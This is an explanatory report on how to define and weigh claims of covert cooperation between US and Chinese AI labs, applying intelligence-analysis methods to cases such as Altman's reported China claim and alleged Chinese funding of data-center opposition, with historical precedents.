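# Covert cooperation between US and Chinese AI labs: the evidence and the problem of verifying it

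## What would count as covert cooperation between US and Chinese AI labs?

Covert cooperation between US and Chinese AI labs is the suspected practice of American and Chinese developers secretly working together on the most capable AI models. The two countries lead the field, and their governments treat AI as a matter of national rivalry. A hidden joint project would therefore undercut export controls (rules that require a government license before certain goods or know-how go abroad) and cast doubt on the common view that the two countries are in a race. Many other dealings can resemble covert cooperation, including co-written papers, sales of training data, copied models, smuggled chips and closed-door talks. Distinguishing them requires a definition based on who the parties are and what they could share.

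### The parties

An AI lab is a company or institute that trains its own AI models. A frontier model is one at or near the highest general capability reached at the time. According to *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026), the US companies competing at the frontier are mainly OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google, which makes Gemini. Meta, Amazon and Elon Musk's xAI also build models.

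China has dozens of model makers, including DeepSeek, Z.ai, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, ByteDance, Tencent, Baidu, Huawei and Meituan. A claim that "China" is working secretly with an American lab is therefore hard to check until someone names the Chinese lab. The German broadcaster DW puts China's lag behind the United States at a few months, so a Chinese lab might have something to offer an American partner as well as something to gain.

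Both groups of labs depend on suppliers. The American company Nvidia designs the best-known AI chips, and US rules restrict what it may sell to China. Chinese chips are an alternative, and Gul reports that Meituan trained its LongCat 2.0 model entirely on them. American data vendors such as Scale AI, Surge AI and Mercor sell developers expert-written examples, grades and practice tasks. Universities train the researchers and employ many of them.

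The two governments may be sponsoring a joint project, or the labs may be hiding it from them. Relations between the governments are poor. President Trump and President Xi agreed in May 2026 to restart official AI talks, which had not been held since 2024, but as of September 20 the dedicated round that American officials wanted had not taken place, according to the commentary *Deep mutual distrust will scupper US-China co-operation on AI* (2026). *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (Global Times, 2026), an article in a Chinese state newspaper, notes that Washington ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products from their systems shortly before an internet conference in China in early November.

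### How developers make a frontier model

An AI model of this kind is a very large network of simple units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number called a weight, and training adjusts the weights so that the model makes fewer mistakes. The finished weights are stored in a computer file, and anyone who has the file can run the model.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, divides AI development into stages. Developers first collect and clean a huge amount of text, images and other data. In pre-training, they train a model on this data for weeks or months, using tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, to produce a base model with broad general knowledge. In post-training, they refine the base model with smaller sets of worked examples and with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts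 tasks and receives a reward for good attempts. They then build the model into a product, release it and keep updating it. By the end of 2025, developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Two labs could share any of the inputs to this process. Compute, the processing power used in training, is the bulkiest, but one lab could share it without shipping hardware by giving the other time on its chips.

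Early models learned mostly from raw internet text, but developers now also pay for simulated workplaces in which a model practices real jobs. This kind of data is expensive to make and easy to copy. *America Must Protect Its Training Data* (Dagher, 2026) reports that, for one recent set of tasks, Mercor hired 256 professionals with an average of nearly 13 years' experience. They spent five to ten days building imitation companies, with internal files and working software.

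Algorithms, broadly meaning the methods and design choices behind a model, take up the least space. A few pages of code or a conversation can convey a valuable training method. People also remember these methods, as well as what their lab tried and abandoned, which rarely appears in a paper.

A lab can also share a finished model, either by handing over the weights or by letting someone else distill it, which means training another model (the student) on the outputs of the first (the teacher). Some researchers have improved a model this way with as few as 1,000 examples. Distillation needs a stronger teacher, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes it as a way to spread advanced capabilities rather than directly extend them.

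Different developers sometimes handle different stages of training the same model. Two labs could therefore divide the work without sharing buildings or chips. One would pre-train a base model and send the weights to the other, which would do the post-training.

### Three tests

Covert cooperation is joint work that both sides agree to and deliberately conceal. For AI labs this gives three tests:

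- **Consent.** Both sides agree to the work.
- **Joint frontier research.** People on both sides contribute to making a frontier model, or to developing the methods for one, and both sides share in the results.
- **Concealment.** The parties take steps to keep outsiders from learning of the work.

Whether both sides have consented depends on whether the sides are the labs or the individuals involved. If an engineer at an American lab breaks company rules by sending unreleased code to a friend at a Chinese lab, the two people may be cooperating, but the American lab has not agreed to it and would consider it theft. Cooperation can be covert even if some outsiders know about it. A project that both governments knew about and classified would still count.

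Six hypothetical cases show how the tests work.

| Case | Do both sides agree? | Is it joint frontier research? | Do they conceal it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| American and Chinese researchers publish a paper together | Yes | Sometimes | No |
| A US company sells a Chinese lab data or technical services | Yes | No, if it is an ordinary sale | Sometimes |
| An intruder steals a file and a rival lab obtains it | No | No | One side does |
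| A Chinese lab trains on a US model's outputs without permission | No | No | One side does |
| Experts from both countries discuss AI policy in private | Yes | No | In part |
| Two labs train a frontier model together and hide it | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Joint papers are common, but they are open cooperation, since the authors print their names and employers on the first page. MERICS's *AI entanglements*, a study of European-Chinese research ties, cites a database with 64,325 AI publications that Chinese and American authors wrote together between 2010 and 2021, nearly three times as many as British and American authors wrote together.

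Cooperation requires both sides to agree, so theft and copying don't count, although their secrecy makes them easy to confuse with a conspiracy. On March 30, 2026, a hacking group called Lapsus$ claimed to have taken four terabytes of Mercor's data. The alleged price for a nonexclusive copy was $1 million, according to ChinaTalk's *Data Hacks and the US-China AI Race*. If a Chinese lab had bought the files, it would have obtained material of great value to American developers without any of them consenting.

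US and Chinese officials disagree about whether Chinese developers copied the outputs of American models. On September 8, 2026, the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency CISA accused Chinese developers, including DeepSeek, Alibaba, Moonshot AI and Z.ai, of distilling American models on an industrial scale since at least late 2024. The agencies said the developers had sent their requests through multiple pathways to gain unauthorized access. China's foreign ministry called such accusations unfounded, as Chan (2026) reported in *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation*. Neither account describes cooperation, because the agencies treat the US labs as victims and China denies the copying. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google also share information to detect such copying, as unwilling parties would, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI, Anthropic, Google Unite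 to Combat Model Copying in China* (2026).

Distillation would count as covert cooperation if an American lab secretly gave a Chinese lab permission to train on its outputs, because both would have agreed to it and both would be hiding it. Whether it was also joint research would depend on how much the American lab took part in the training. Distillation itself is an ordinary technique. In testimony to the US Senate, Toner (2026) described one use of it that people largely regard as legitimate as long as the researchers are not building a commercial competitor.

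Private policy meetings are a real but different kind of cooperation, which doesn't produce AI models. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* (2026), a student prize essay by Yaqi Li, describes several. The Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, and Tsinghua University have held twelve rounds of talks since October 2019. The International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between leading researchers, had met five times by the time Li wrote. The discussions are private, but the organizers announce them and publish results, such as a glossary of AI terms and a list of "red lines" that AI systems should not cross.

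The paid service is the hardest case to classify. Dagher describes labs that buy training data, run experiments, find out what their model still cannot do and then place a new order. A vendor in that position influences how a frontier model turns out, but it is still selling an input, since it does not help run the training and gets no share in the model. If the vendor's and the lab's engineers began to design the training together, shared the results and hid the arrangement, the sales contract would be a cover for a joint project, and the case would belong in the last row of the table.

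### Secret, unpublicized and illegal

Companies don't announce most of their contracts. An undisclosed tie is a contact, sale or service that nobody made public, whether or not anyone tried to hide it. In late November 2026 The Information reported in *Mercor Plans Asia Expansion as Demand for AI Training Data Grows*, citing two people with knowledge of the plan, that Mercor planned to open an office in Asia and look for customers there, including Chinese model developers. The plan had not been public until then, but calling it covert would take evidence that someone tried to hide it, such as a shell company, a false invoice or an instruction to staff to lie.

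Covert cooperation is not necessarily illegal. Dagher wants Washington to ban sales of training data to Chinese labs because "virtually no laws govern" them now. The Justice Department already restricts bulk sales of Americans' personal data to China, but the rule excludes data that does not relate to an individual, which includes much AI training data. A vendor could therefore hide a sale of that training data to a Chinese lab without breaking any law. US and Chinese companies can also do business openly. Microsoft, as Global Times points out, publicly offers DeepSeek's R1 model to customers of its Azure cloud service.

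### Three versions of the claim, and the traces each would leave

People who say American and Chinese labs are secretly working together could mean any of three things. In the weak version, individual researchers in the two countries trade unpublished ideas. In the middle version, a company in one country gives undisclosed technical help to a lab in the other, such as engineering advice, custom data or access to chips. In the strong version, two labs jointly train a frontier model and hide the collaboration.

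Evidence for a weaker version does little to support a stronger one, because they involve different kinds of acts. Two friends who discuss their work over dinner have not committed their employers to anything. The strong version meets the definition of covert cooperation outright, but a trade in ideas meets it only if the researchers are developing something together and hiding it, and technical help meets it only if the helper joins in the research.

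The versions also differ in what they would leave behind. The traces in the table are inferences from what each kind of work requires.

| Trace | Individuals trade ideas | A company gives undisclosed help | Two labs train a model together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contracts | Probably none | A service agreement, perhaps through a subsidiary or reseller | Terms on cost, ownership and access to the weights |
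| Payments | None, or small fees | Invoices, and revenue in the seller's accounts | Very large sums that both labs must explain to their auditors |
| Shared code | Messages and fragments of code | Data sets, error reports, technical support records | A common code base and repeated transfers of weights |
| Chip use | None | Little, unless the help consists of chip access | Thousands of chips busy for weeks with no announced model to account for them |
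| Travel | Conferences and personal visits | Visits by sales staff and engineers | Frequent visits or long stays by technical staff |
| Witnesses | A handful of people | Account managers, engineers, contractors, finance staff | Researchers, executives, lawyers and data center operators in two countries |

The weak version could have happened many times and left almost nothing for an outsider to find. Undisclosed help would be easier to detect. Dagher observes that data vendors have only a handful of large customers and that the leading vendors each employ tens of thousands of contractors. The US government already pays whistleblowers bounties of 10 to 30 percent for reporting certain sanctions violations. Dagher uses these facts to argue that a ban on data sales would be enforceable, and they also suggest that a journalist would eventually learn of a hidden sale.

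A joint training run should leave the most traces, although the labs could make it less conspicuous. Newer techniques let developers train a model on chips spread over several sites. If the labs split the stages of training between them, the most important exchange might be a single file of weights. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* also acknowledges that outsiders know little about how companies develop their most advanced models, especially the ones they never release. Many of the traces in the right-hand column would be in private records that only an insider, a court or an investigator could reach.

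Three short English-language searches of news and the web, up to early December 2026, found no credible published allegation that an American and a Chinese lab had jointly trained a frontier model. The searches did not cover Chinese-language sources or specifically target whistleblower complaints.

The nearest match was an American antitrust suit, which ChinaTechNews.com covered in *For once, Big Tech agreed on something* (2026). The plaintiffs accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind of illegally agreeing to slow AI development at the expense of paying subscribers. All four defendants are Western labs, and the alleged agreement is to hold back, whereas the strong version of covert cooperation involves labs building something together. Much of the alleged coordination was also public. On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for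 an industry-wide slowdown, and the heads of the other three labs publicly agreed the same day.

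## How should a claim of secret joint research be weighed?

An allegation of secret joint research could come from an anonymous post, a leaked contract, a rival company or a member of Congress. Outsiders could rarely confirm or refute it outright, so they need a way to decide how far to believe it. Intelligence analysts and human rights investigators have the same difficulty, and their written methods can be combined into six steps:

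1. State the claim precisely.
2. List the rival explanations.
3. Work out what each explanation predicts.
4. Grade the source and the information separately.
5. Trace every report to its origin.
6. State a probability, and say how solid its basis is.

Most of this comes from two American documents. *Analytic Standards* (2015), usually called ICD 203, is a directive from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI) that applies to all US intelligence agencies. *Psychology of Intelligence Analysis* (Heuer, 1999) collects articles written for CIA analysts on how people reach judgments from incomplete information.

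The directive, ICD 203, grew out of an intelligence failure. The October 2002 estimate of Iraq's weapons programs was followed by a war and a fruitless search for those weapons. The National Intelligence University notes that the estimate contained statements of confidence that it did not explain. In 2004 Congress required agencies to check whether their analysts expressed uncertainty properly, and ICD 203 followed in 2007.

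### The claim and its rivals

A testable claim names two labs, a model and a period. It also specifies whether the labs' staff exchanged ideas, one lab gave the other undisclosed help, or the two trained a model together, since evidence for one of these does little to support the others.

People usually start with the explanation they find most likely, look for support and stop when they have enough. In the chapter *Analysis of Competing Hypotheses*, Heuer warns that they will nearly always find support, since most of it also fits other explanations. His method therefore starts with a full list of possible explanations. For a Chinese model that resembles an American one, these would include a joint project, an undisclosed sale of data or services, copying or theft, and independent work with coincidentally similar results. If the evidence is a document, the list should also include forgery.

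Heuer also separates unproven hypotheses, which have no evidence for them, from disproved ones, which have positive evidence against them. Analysts should keep unproven hypotheses on the list, especially those that involve deception, because a competent deceiver leaves little evidence.

That advice is sound but easy to misuse. Someone who treats every empty search as a sign of a better cover-up has made the claim of secret joint research impossible to refute. Investigators can avoid this by asking what even a careful cover-up could not hide.

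### What each explanation predicts

In Heuer's method, the analyst lists the explanations across the top of a table and the evidence down the side, then takes one piece of evidence at a time and judges how well it fits each explanation. Evidence that fits all of them equally well has no diagnostic value, meaning it doesn't help the analyst choose between them. Heuer compares it to a fever, from which a doctor can tell that a patient is ill but not which illness the patient has.

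The entries below are illustrative.

| Evidence | Joint project | Undisclosed sale | Copying or theft | No connection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A Chinese model calls itself by an American model's name | Fits | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| The Chinese lab pays the American lab | Fits | Fits | Poor fit | Poor fit |
| The American lab reports the Chinese lab to the authorities | Poor fit | Poor fit | Fits | Poor fit |
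| Authentic logs show engineers from both labs running one training job | Fits | Poor fit | Does not fit | Does not fit |

The model's name is nearly useless for choosing between the columns, because a model can pick up another model's name from ordinary web text. It gets attention because it is easy to show in a screenshot. The payment rules out more, but only the logs clearly favor a joint project over a sale.

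After filling in the table, the analyst reads down each column and tries to reject explanations. The best explanation is usually the one with the least evidence against it, because it is easy to find many facts compatible with almost any explanation. Heuer then asks how the conclusion would change if the few decisive pieces of evidence were wrong. Here the case for a joint project depends on the logs, so an investigator should spend most of their time checking whether the logs are genuine.

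Missing evidence belongs in the table too. Heuer argues that before writing "there is no evidence", analysts should consider whether they could realistically expect to see any. In 1998 India tested nuclear weapons after US intelligence had reported no indication that it would do so in the near term. If India was hiding its preparations, analysts could infer little about its plans from not seeing any.

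A lack of reports is very weak evidence against the claim that individual researchers trade ideas, because doing so would leave almost no traces. A joint training run should leave many traces, so years without any report of one would be evidence that it hadn't happened. How strong that evidence is depends on how often secrets of similar size have leaked in the past.

### Grades for sources and information

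ICD 203 requires analysts to describe what affects a source's quality, including its access to the facts, its motives, its expertise and whether someone may be deceiving it. The Admiralty scale, which British naval intelligence developed around the Second World War and NATO members later adopted, summarizes such judgments with a letter and a number.

| Letter | The source | Number | The information |
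|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reliable | 1 | Confirmed by other sources |
| B | Usually reliable | 2 | Probably true |
| C | Fairly reliable | 3 | Possibly true |
| D | Not usually reliable | 4 | Doubtful |
| E | Unreliable | 5 | Improbable |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | 6 | Truth cannot be judged |

The source and the information are graded separately because good sources pass on rumors and bad sources sometimes hold genuine documents. If an engineer whose earlier tips were accurate repeats cafeteria gossip about a deal with a Chinese lab, the report might be graded B6 (usually reliable source, truth cannot be judged). If an unknown account posts training logs that match the chip use at a known data center, the report might be graded F2 (reliability cannot be judged, probably true). The second report deserves more attention, although its source looks worse.

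Almost everyone with inside knowledge of AI has a stake in the subject. American labs gain from stricter rules on Chinese competitors, chip sellers gain from looser ones, and politicians in both countries gain from looking tough. A statement that serves the speaker's interests may still be true, but the speaker's stake is a reason to look for support from someone who doesn't share it. A statement that damages the speaker's interests deserves some extra weight.

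### Reports and their origin

Suppose a newspaper obtains a letter that describes a joint project, and nine other outlets write about the newspaper's story. The ten articles amount to one piece of evidence, because if the letter is a forgery, all ten are wrong. Another outlet adds evidence only by doing its own reporting, for instance by finding a witness who knows of the project and has never seen the letter.

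Finding the origin of a report depends partly on good record keeping. The *Berkeley Protocol on Digital Open Source Investigations* (2020), from the UN human rights office (OHCHR) and the University of California, Berkeley, sets standards for using online material to investigate war crimes and human rights abuses. A 2025 guide with the short title *Berkeley Protocol* lists six phases: online inquiry, preliminary assessment, collection, preservation, verification and analysis.

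An investigator applying the protocol's phases to AI labs would first save a job advertisement, company registration or model file before anyone could delete or change it. The investigator would record where and when it was found and compute a digital fingerprint, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file. Only then would the investigator check whether the item is what it appears to be and build an argument on it. The protocol suits courts, where an opponent will challenge every step. Few news stories about AI meet that standard.

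### A worked example with made-up numbers

Bayes's rule is the standard way to combine a starting probability with new evidence. In its simplest form, it multiplies the odds before the evidence by a likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

All the numbers below are illustrative. The claim that two particular labs are secretly training a frontier model together starts with odds of 1 to 999, or a probability of 0.1%. This is the base rate, a judgment of how common such projects are among comparable pairs of labs.

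Now suppose the Chinese lab's model calls itself by the American model's name. If the chance of this is 50% with a joint project and 40% without one, the likelihood ratio is 50 ÷ 40, or 1.25. The odds rise to 1.25 to 999, and the probability rises only slightly, from 0.1% to about 0.13%.

Authenticated records of joint training are much stronger evidence. Suppose there is a 5% chance that such records would surface if the project were real, and a 0.01% chance that false records would surface and pass the checks if it were not. Authenticated records would then be 500 times as likely if the project were real, but finding them would raise the probability of the claim to only about 33%, because it was so improbable at the start.

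The table starts again from 1 to 999 in every row.

| Evidence | Likelihood ratio | Probability afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| The model uses an American model's name | 1.25 | 0.13% |
| Ten articles resting on one letter, counted once | 2 | 0.2% |
| The same ten articles, wrongly counted ten times | 1,024 | 51% |
| A thorough search finds nothing | 0.2 | 0.02% |
| A shallow search finds nothing | 0.95 | 0.095% |
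| Authenticated joint training records | 500 | 33% |

Tracing the ten articles to their source matters because a reader could otherwise count the same letter ten times. If the letter is twice as likely to exist if the claim is true than if it is false, it doubles the odds that the claim is true. A reader who doubles the odds once for each article multiplies them by 1,024 and ends up thinking the project more likely than not because of a single letter. Likelihood ratios can be multiplied this way only when the pieces of evidence are independent.

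Finding no evidence matters more when the search was likely to find a real project. If a thorough search would find one 80% of the time, finding nothing cuts the odds that the project exists to a fifth of what they were. If a shallow search would find one only 5% of the time, finding nothing barely changes the odds. The three short English-language searches that found no allegation of a joint training run are closer to the shallow search.

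The starting odds are the weakest part of the calculation because nobody has a list of all secret AI projects from which to compute them. Given the same training records, someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99 ends up about 83% confident in the claim, while someone who starts with odds of 1 to 99,999 ends up about 0.5% confident. Two reasonable people could therefore accept every document as genuine and still disagree about the claim, and the calculation would show that they differ over the base rate.

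### Probability and confidence

ICD 203 gives analysts a fixed vocabulary for probability:

| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Almost no chance | 1–5% |
| Very unlikely | 5–20% |
| Unlikely | 20–45% |
| Roughly even chance | 45–55% |
| Likely | 55–80% |
| Very likely | 80–95% |
| Almost certain | 95–99% |

In the example, the joint project's probability was below the bottom of the scale before the training records surfaced, and would be rated "unlikely" afterward.

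Confidence describes the basis for the judgment, such as the amount and quality of the sources. An estimate of 50% deserves high confidence when it is the chance that a fair coin lands heads, but the same estimate for a rumor about two labs might be little better than a guess. ICD 203 bars analysts from putting a probability and a confidence level in the same sentence, so that readers don't confuse the two. A proper report on the example would read: "It is unlikely that the labs trained the model together. Confidence in this judgment is low, because it rests on one set of records and an uncertain base rate."

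Analysts should also say in advance what would change their minds. Heuer recommends this because people find it easy to explain away an inconvenient development after it has happened. A second insider with no link to the first records would raise the probability of the joint project, and a full account of what the labs' chips were doing at the time would lower it.

### How much proof is enough

Different professions act on different amounts of proof, so "proven" can mean several things in a story about AI and China.

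| Who decides | Usual standard | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Journalists | No fixed legal threshold before publication; many newsrooms want two independent sources or an authentic document | A story, and possibly a correction or a libel suit |
| Intelligence analysts | None; they report any probability that matters, with its basis | Advice to officials |
| Regulators | For US civil penalties, generally that a violation is more likely than not; less for some preventive measures | Fines, license requirements, trade restrictions |
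| Criminal courts | Proof beyond reasonable doubt | Conviction and possible prison |

Preventive measures can require much less proof than a conviction. The US Commerce Department may put a foreign company on its Entity List, which makes suppliers get a license before selling it controlled goods. To list a company, officials need reasonable cause, backed by specific facts, to believe that it acts against US security or foreign policy interests or poses a significant risk of doing so. A listing is evidence that officials were worried, and it may reflect good secret information, but no court has tested the basis for it.

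Criminal courts have the strictest standard of proof. American law does not define "reasonable doubt" as a number, but a 33% probability of guilt is far too low to convict. An acquittal or a dropped charge means that prosecutors did not make their case, but an analyst cannot infer from it how likely the allegation is to be true. This applies to the failed US prosecutions of scientists with ties to China. A charge that never reached a verdict is not proof of guilt either.

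An intelligence analyst who thinks there is a 33% chance that the joint project exists should report it, since it would matter a great deal if true. A regulator might begin an inquiry. A careful newspaper could report that the records exist and what its reporters found when they checked, without stating as fact that the project exists.

### Altman and the "AGI Manhattan Project"

An earlier claim about hidden Chinese AI work shows how the steps apply in practice. In 2017 Sam Altman, who now runs OpenAI, reportedly told US intelligence officials that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that can learn any intellectual task a person can, and the Manhattan Project was the secret American program that built the first atomic bombs. The alleged Chinese project had no American partner.

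The report comes from an April 2026 New Yorker investigation by Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz. According to Free Press Journal's summary, *Sam Altman Accused Of Attempting To Secure Billions From US Government*, Altman said OpenAI needed billions in government money to keep up. When officials asked for evidence, he reportedly replied, "I've heard things." He made similar claims at several meetings and promised proof but never provided it. Officials who investigated found no evidence of the project, and one later called the claim a "sales pitch."

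Altman called the profile "incendiary" in a long statement that week, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Responds to ‘Incendiary’ New Yorker Article and Molotov Cocktail Attack*. A search up to early December 2026 found no public reply from him to the China claim.

The reported statement was very weak evidence of a Chinese project. The speaker wanted money for a purpose that the threat would justify, and nobody could trace the claim beyond "things" he had heard. On the Admiralty scale, the information would have been a 6 when officials first heard it. Their later check made it less credible, because a program that large would need budgets, buildings and mass hiring, and American intelligence might expect to notice some of these. How much less credible depends on how hard they looked, since well-funded agencies can miss things, as they did with the Indian tests.

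The rumor could also have started with someone who heard about China's public AI plans and retold them as a secret crash program. Chinese interest in AGI was no secret, and in July 2017 Beijing published a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030. William Hannas and Huey-Meei Chang of Georgetown University told Kuo in an interview for The Diplomat that their team had studied thousands of Chinese AI documents and found that the documents use the English and Chinese terms for AGI interchangeably.

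Whether Altman said it is a separate question. Semafor's *New Yorker investigation raises questions over Sam Altman’s trustworthiness* (2026) and other coverage repeated the magazine's findings without independently confirming the 2017 meetings. Marantz told WNYC Studios' *Sam Altman’s Trust Issues at OpenAI* that Altman constantly compared AI to the Manhattan Project, and cited an email Altman sent to Elon Musk in May 2015. The email makes the reported wording more plausible, but the public still depends on the New Yorker's sources for what Altman told officials about China.

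### Does China fund opposition to American data centers?

By 2026 many Americans were trying to stop construction of AI data centers, and some investors and politicians blamed China. NPR examined this theory on June 10 in a story that WNYC ran as *The theory taking the rich by storm*. It quoted Interior Secretary Doug Burgum as saying that the opposition was not "organic and local" and that some of it was "foreign-sourced dark money."

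The theory combines three claims that need separate treatment: that Chinese accounts post against data centers, that these posts have turned Americans against data centers, and that China pays American groups to campaign.

The evidence for the posts is good. OpenAI's *“Data Center Bandwagon” Campaign* (2026) describes a cluster of ChatGPT accounts that the company had banned. The operators wrote their requests in Simplified Chinese and asked for comments and comic strips about rising electricity costs, which they posted while posing as Americans. They probably worked for a private Chinese technology company with provincial-level government clients. According to Walker's *China is secretly fueling America's data center rage* (2026), X reported a further set of accounts in August. About 200 of the 200,000 accounts in a suspected Chinese operation had posted about AI and energy in ways that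 could manipulate the debate.

OpenAI and X each worked from their own records, so their findings support each other better than two articles about one report would. Both companies also have an interest in the answer, since OpenAI needs data centers and X's owner, Elon Musk, has his own AI business.

Ben Nimmo, who leads OpenAI's threat investigations, nevertheless told reporters that the debate existed before the posts and that the company saw no signs that the operation had succeeded. Walker cites University of Pennsylvania surveys in which 61% of Americans opposed new data centers in their area in early August 2026, up 12 points from February and March. Either effective propaganda or ordinary anger about power bills could explain that rise, so the surveys don't establish whether the posts changed opinion.

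The private firm Alethea published one of the most influential studies of foreign activity, and a New York Times article in July relied heavily on it. *All Smokescreen, No Fire in Data Center Foreign Influence Claims* (Richards, 2026) found that nearly every example in the study involved foreign accounts and outlets translating, reposting or reworking material from American journalists and researchers. Alethea told Richards that its analysis "does not attempt to measure impact." Counting the Times, Alethea and the foreign posts as three confirmations would mean counting much of the same material several times.

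The funding claim is the most serious one, and it is also the weakest when applied to the groups that investors have named. Kevin O'Leary, a television personality who is investing in a giant data center in Utah, accused the nonprofit Alliance for a Better Utah and the consulting firm Elevate Strategies of working for the Chinese government. The nonprofit's communications director recalled him alleging that the Chinese Communist Party had provided millions of dollars.

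NPR checked that claim against the nonprofit's tax documents, which showed revenue of about $200,000 in 2024, in line with the previous decade. Secret payments might never appear in a tax filing, but millions of dollars passing through a group of that size should have left some trace. Fortune (2026), covering a defamation suit against O'Leary and Fox News, quoted his June 25 statement that he had "no evidence" that China funded the organizations or people he had named. Fox said it had corrected the record on every program that carried his comments.

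NPR found people who thought the theory had some merit. The Bitcoin Policy Institute, which mainly advocates for the crypto industry, had published a report in May describing Chinese state media, foreign billionaires and American leftists as working together. NPR judged that the report offered little direct evidence, and several of the groups it named denied Chinese funding. Darren Linvill, who tracks foreign influence campaigns at Clemson University, said of a coordinated Chinese effort, "we haven't found much." He could not rule out quiet payments to influencers, but saw no need for them because so many real people already objected.

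A narrower version of the funding claim has better support. Masley (2026), in *I'm very skeptical that China has played a meaningful role*, accepts that a billionaire aligned with the Chinese Communist Party has funded small American activist groups. Some of these groups now campaign somewhat more against data centers and, in one or two places, have helped angry residents block one. The tie is real, but money from a sympathetic businessman is not the same as money from Beijing. Masley also thinks local opposition has had a far larger effect than the groups have.

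A politician's request for an investigation shows what the politician suspects, but it adds no evidence unless it comes with new facts. Officials have continued to make such requests. In September, *China ‘throwing gasoline on the fire’ in AI data centers race* (Nomani and Mizell, 2026) reported that House Republicans wanted the tax authorities to look into China-linked funding. On December 3, Representative Pat Fallon asked the Justice Department to investigate links between the Chinese Communist Party and a campaign against a $5 billion project in Maryland, according to *Rep. Pat Fallon asks DOJ to investigate CCP links to anti-data center campaign* (Zimmermann, 2026).

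On the public record, accounts linked to China have almost certainly posted against American data centers, but Chinese money is very unlikely to be the main reason for the opposition. Confidence is high in the judgment about the accounts, because two platforms found them independently, but only moderate in the judgment about money, because private payments are hard to see from outside. Bank records showing that a Chinese state body paid several of the larger campaign groups would be reason to revise the judgment about money.

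## How have secret partnerships between rivals come to light?

Governments that distrusted each other have run secret technical programs together, so rivalry alone doesn't rule out a hidden US-Chinese AI project. Germany and the Soviet Union developed weapons together in the 1920s and early 1930s. The United States secretly helped France's nuclear program from the 1970s, and from about 1980 it worked with China to monitor Soviet missile tests. The French case is the weakest example of cooperation between rivals, since the two countries were allies, though often on bad terms.

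| | Germany and the Soviet Union | United States and France | United States and China |
|---|---|---|---|
| What they shared | Research and training on aircraft, tanks and chemical weapons | Missile know-how, nuclear safety advice, possibly hints on warhead design | Listening stations and the data from them |
| How many people knew | Probably more than 1,000 over the whole period | Probably more than 100 | No public count |
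| Time until the public found out | About 4 years | About 19 years | About 1 year |
| How it came out | A business partner's leak | A professor's interviews | Officials who talked to reporters |

### German weapons work at Lipetsk and Kama

After the First World War, the Treaty of Versailles limited Germany to an army of 100,000 and banned it from making or buying military aircraft, tanks and submarines. The Soviet Union could offer places to develop them secretly. In return it wanted German technology, cheap modern factories and training for its officers and engineers. Both countries also wanted to get rid of Poland, which lay between them. After they restored relations in April 1922, their militaries agreed on a framework for cooperation at secret meetings, according to the historian Ian Johnson in *Sowing the Wind*, published by War on the Rocks.

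At first, German companies took over Soviet factories. Junkers, for example, ran an aircraft plant near Moscow. Joint bases followed. Nearly 1,000 German pilots, observers, mechanics and engineers lived at the Lipetsk air base over its lifetime, and all seven German aircraft manufacturers secretly sent prototypes there. At Kama, a tank school near Kazan, engineers from Krupp, Daimler and M.A.N. tested designs that led to Germany's main tanks of the Second World War. A Soviet officer wrote that the work at Kama had led the Soviets to redesign most of their armored vehicles.

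The partners still distrusted each other. The Soviets stole blueprints when they were dissatisfied with what the Germans gave them. Evidence that one party has stolen from another therefore doesn't rule out cooperation between them.

After the Junkers plant lost a great deal of money, the company's aggrieved owner leaked details of the arrangement to members of the German parliament. The Manchester Guardian published the story on December 3, 1926. The German government fell after a vote of no confidence, although it had known little about what its army was doing. The army had paid for part of the work with funds hidden from the government.

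The work continued, and Lipetsk expanded greatly in 1927. That January, the Allied commission supervising German disarmament reported that Germany had been deceiving it for seven years. Two years after the first scandal, another revealed that Germany was building banned submarines and aircraft. In the Nanovic Institute's *5 Questions with Ian Ona Johnson*, Johnson said one of his most surprising findings was how much outsiders knew at the time and how little they did about it.

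In 1931 a German court sentenced Carl von Ossietzky, editor of the weekly *Die Weltbühne*, and the aviation writer Walter Kreiser to 18 months in prison for revealing that the army was secretly building an air force. Germany's joint bases with the Soviet Union closed only in 1933, partly because Hitler no longer felt he had to hide German rearmament.

### American help with the French bomb

During the 1960s the US government refused to help France build nuclear weapons. France asked the Pentagon for help with its missiles in December 1969, and President Nixon decided to be "forthcoming" after meeting the French president, Georges Pompidou, in February 1970. Declassified papers in the Wilson Center's *U.S. Secret Assistance to the French Nuclear Program, 1969-1975* describe what each side wanted. Nixon and his adviser Henry Kissinger thought a better French force would strengthen the West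 against the Soviet Union. Kissinger also hoped to use the help to keep Western Europe from uniting against American interests. The French wanted to save time and money.

Under rules that France and the United States agreed in 1971, the French sent summaries of technical problems with their existing missiles. The Americans replied with advice, which the two sides then met to discuss. The French soon wanted help with warheads too, but US law restricted the transfer of warhead designs. In 1973 Kissinger and the French defense minister discussed a way around the law called "negative guidance." French scientists would describe what they were planning, and the Americans would tell them if it was wrong. Burr (2011), in *The French Bomb, with Secret U.S. Help*, compares this to a game of 20 questions and notes that it is unclear when such guidance became available.

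AI researchers could help each other in the same way. A warning that a training method has already failed could save another lab months of work, and it needn't leave a written record. Some of the officials who ran the French program later admitted that nobody really knew what American scientists told their French colleagues over lunch and dinner.

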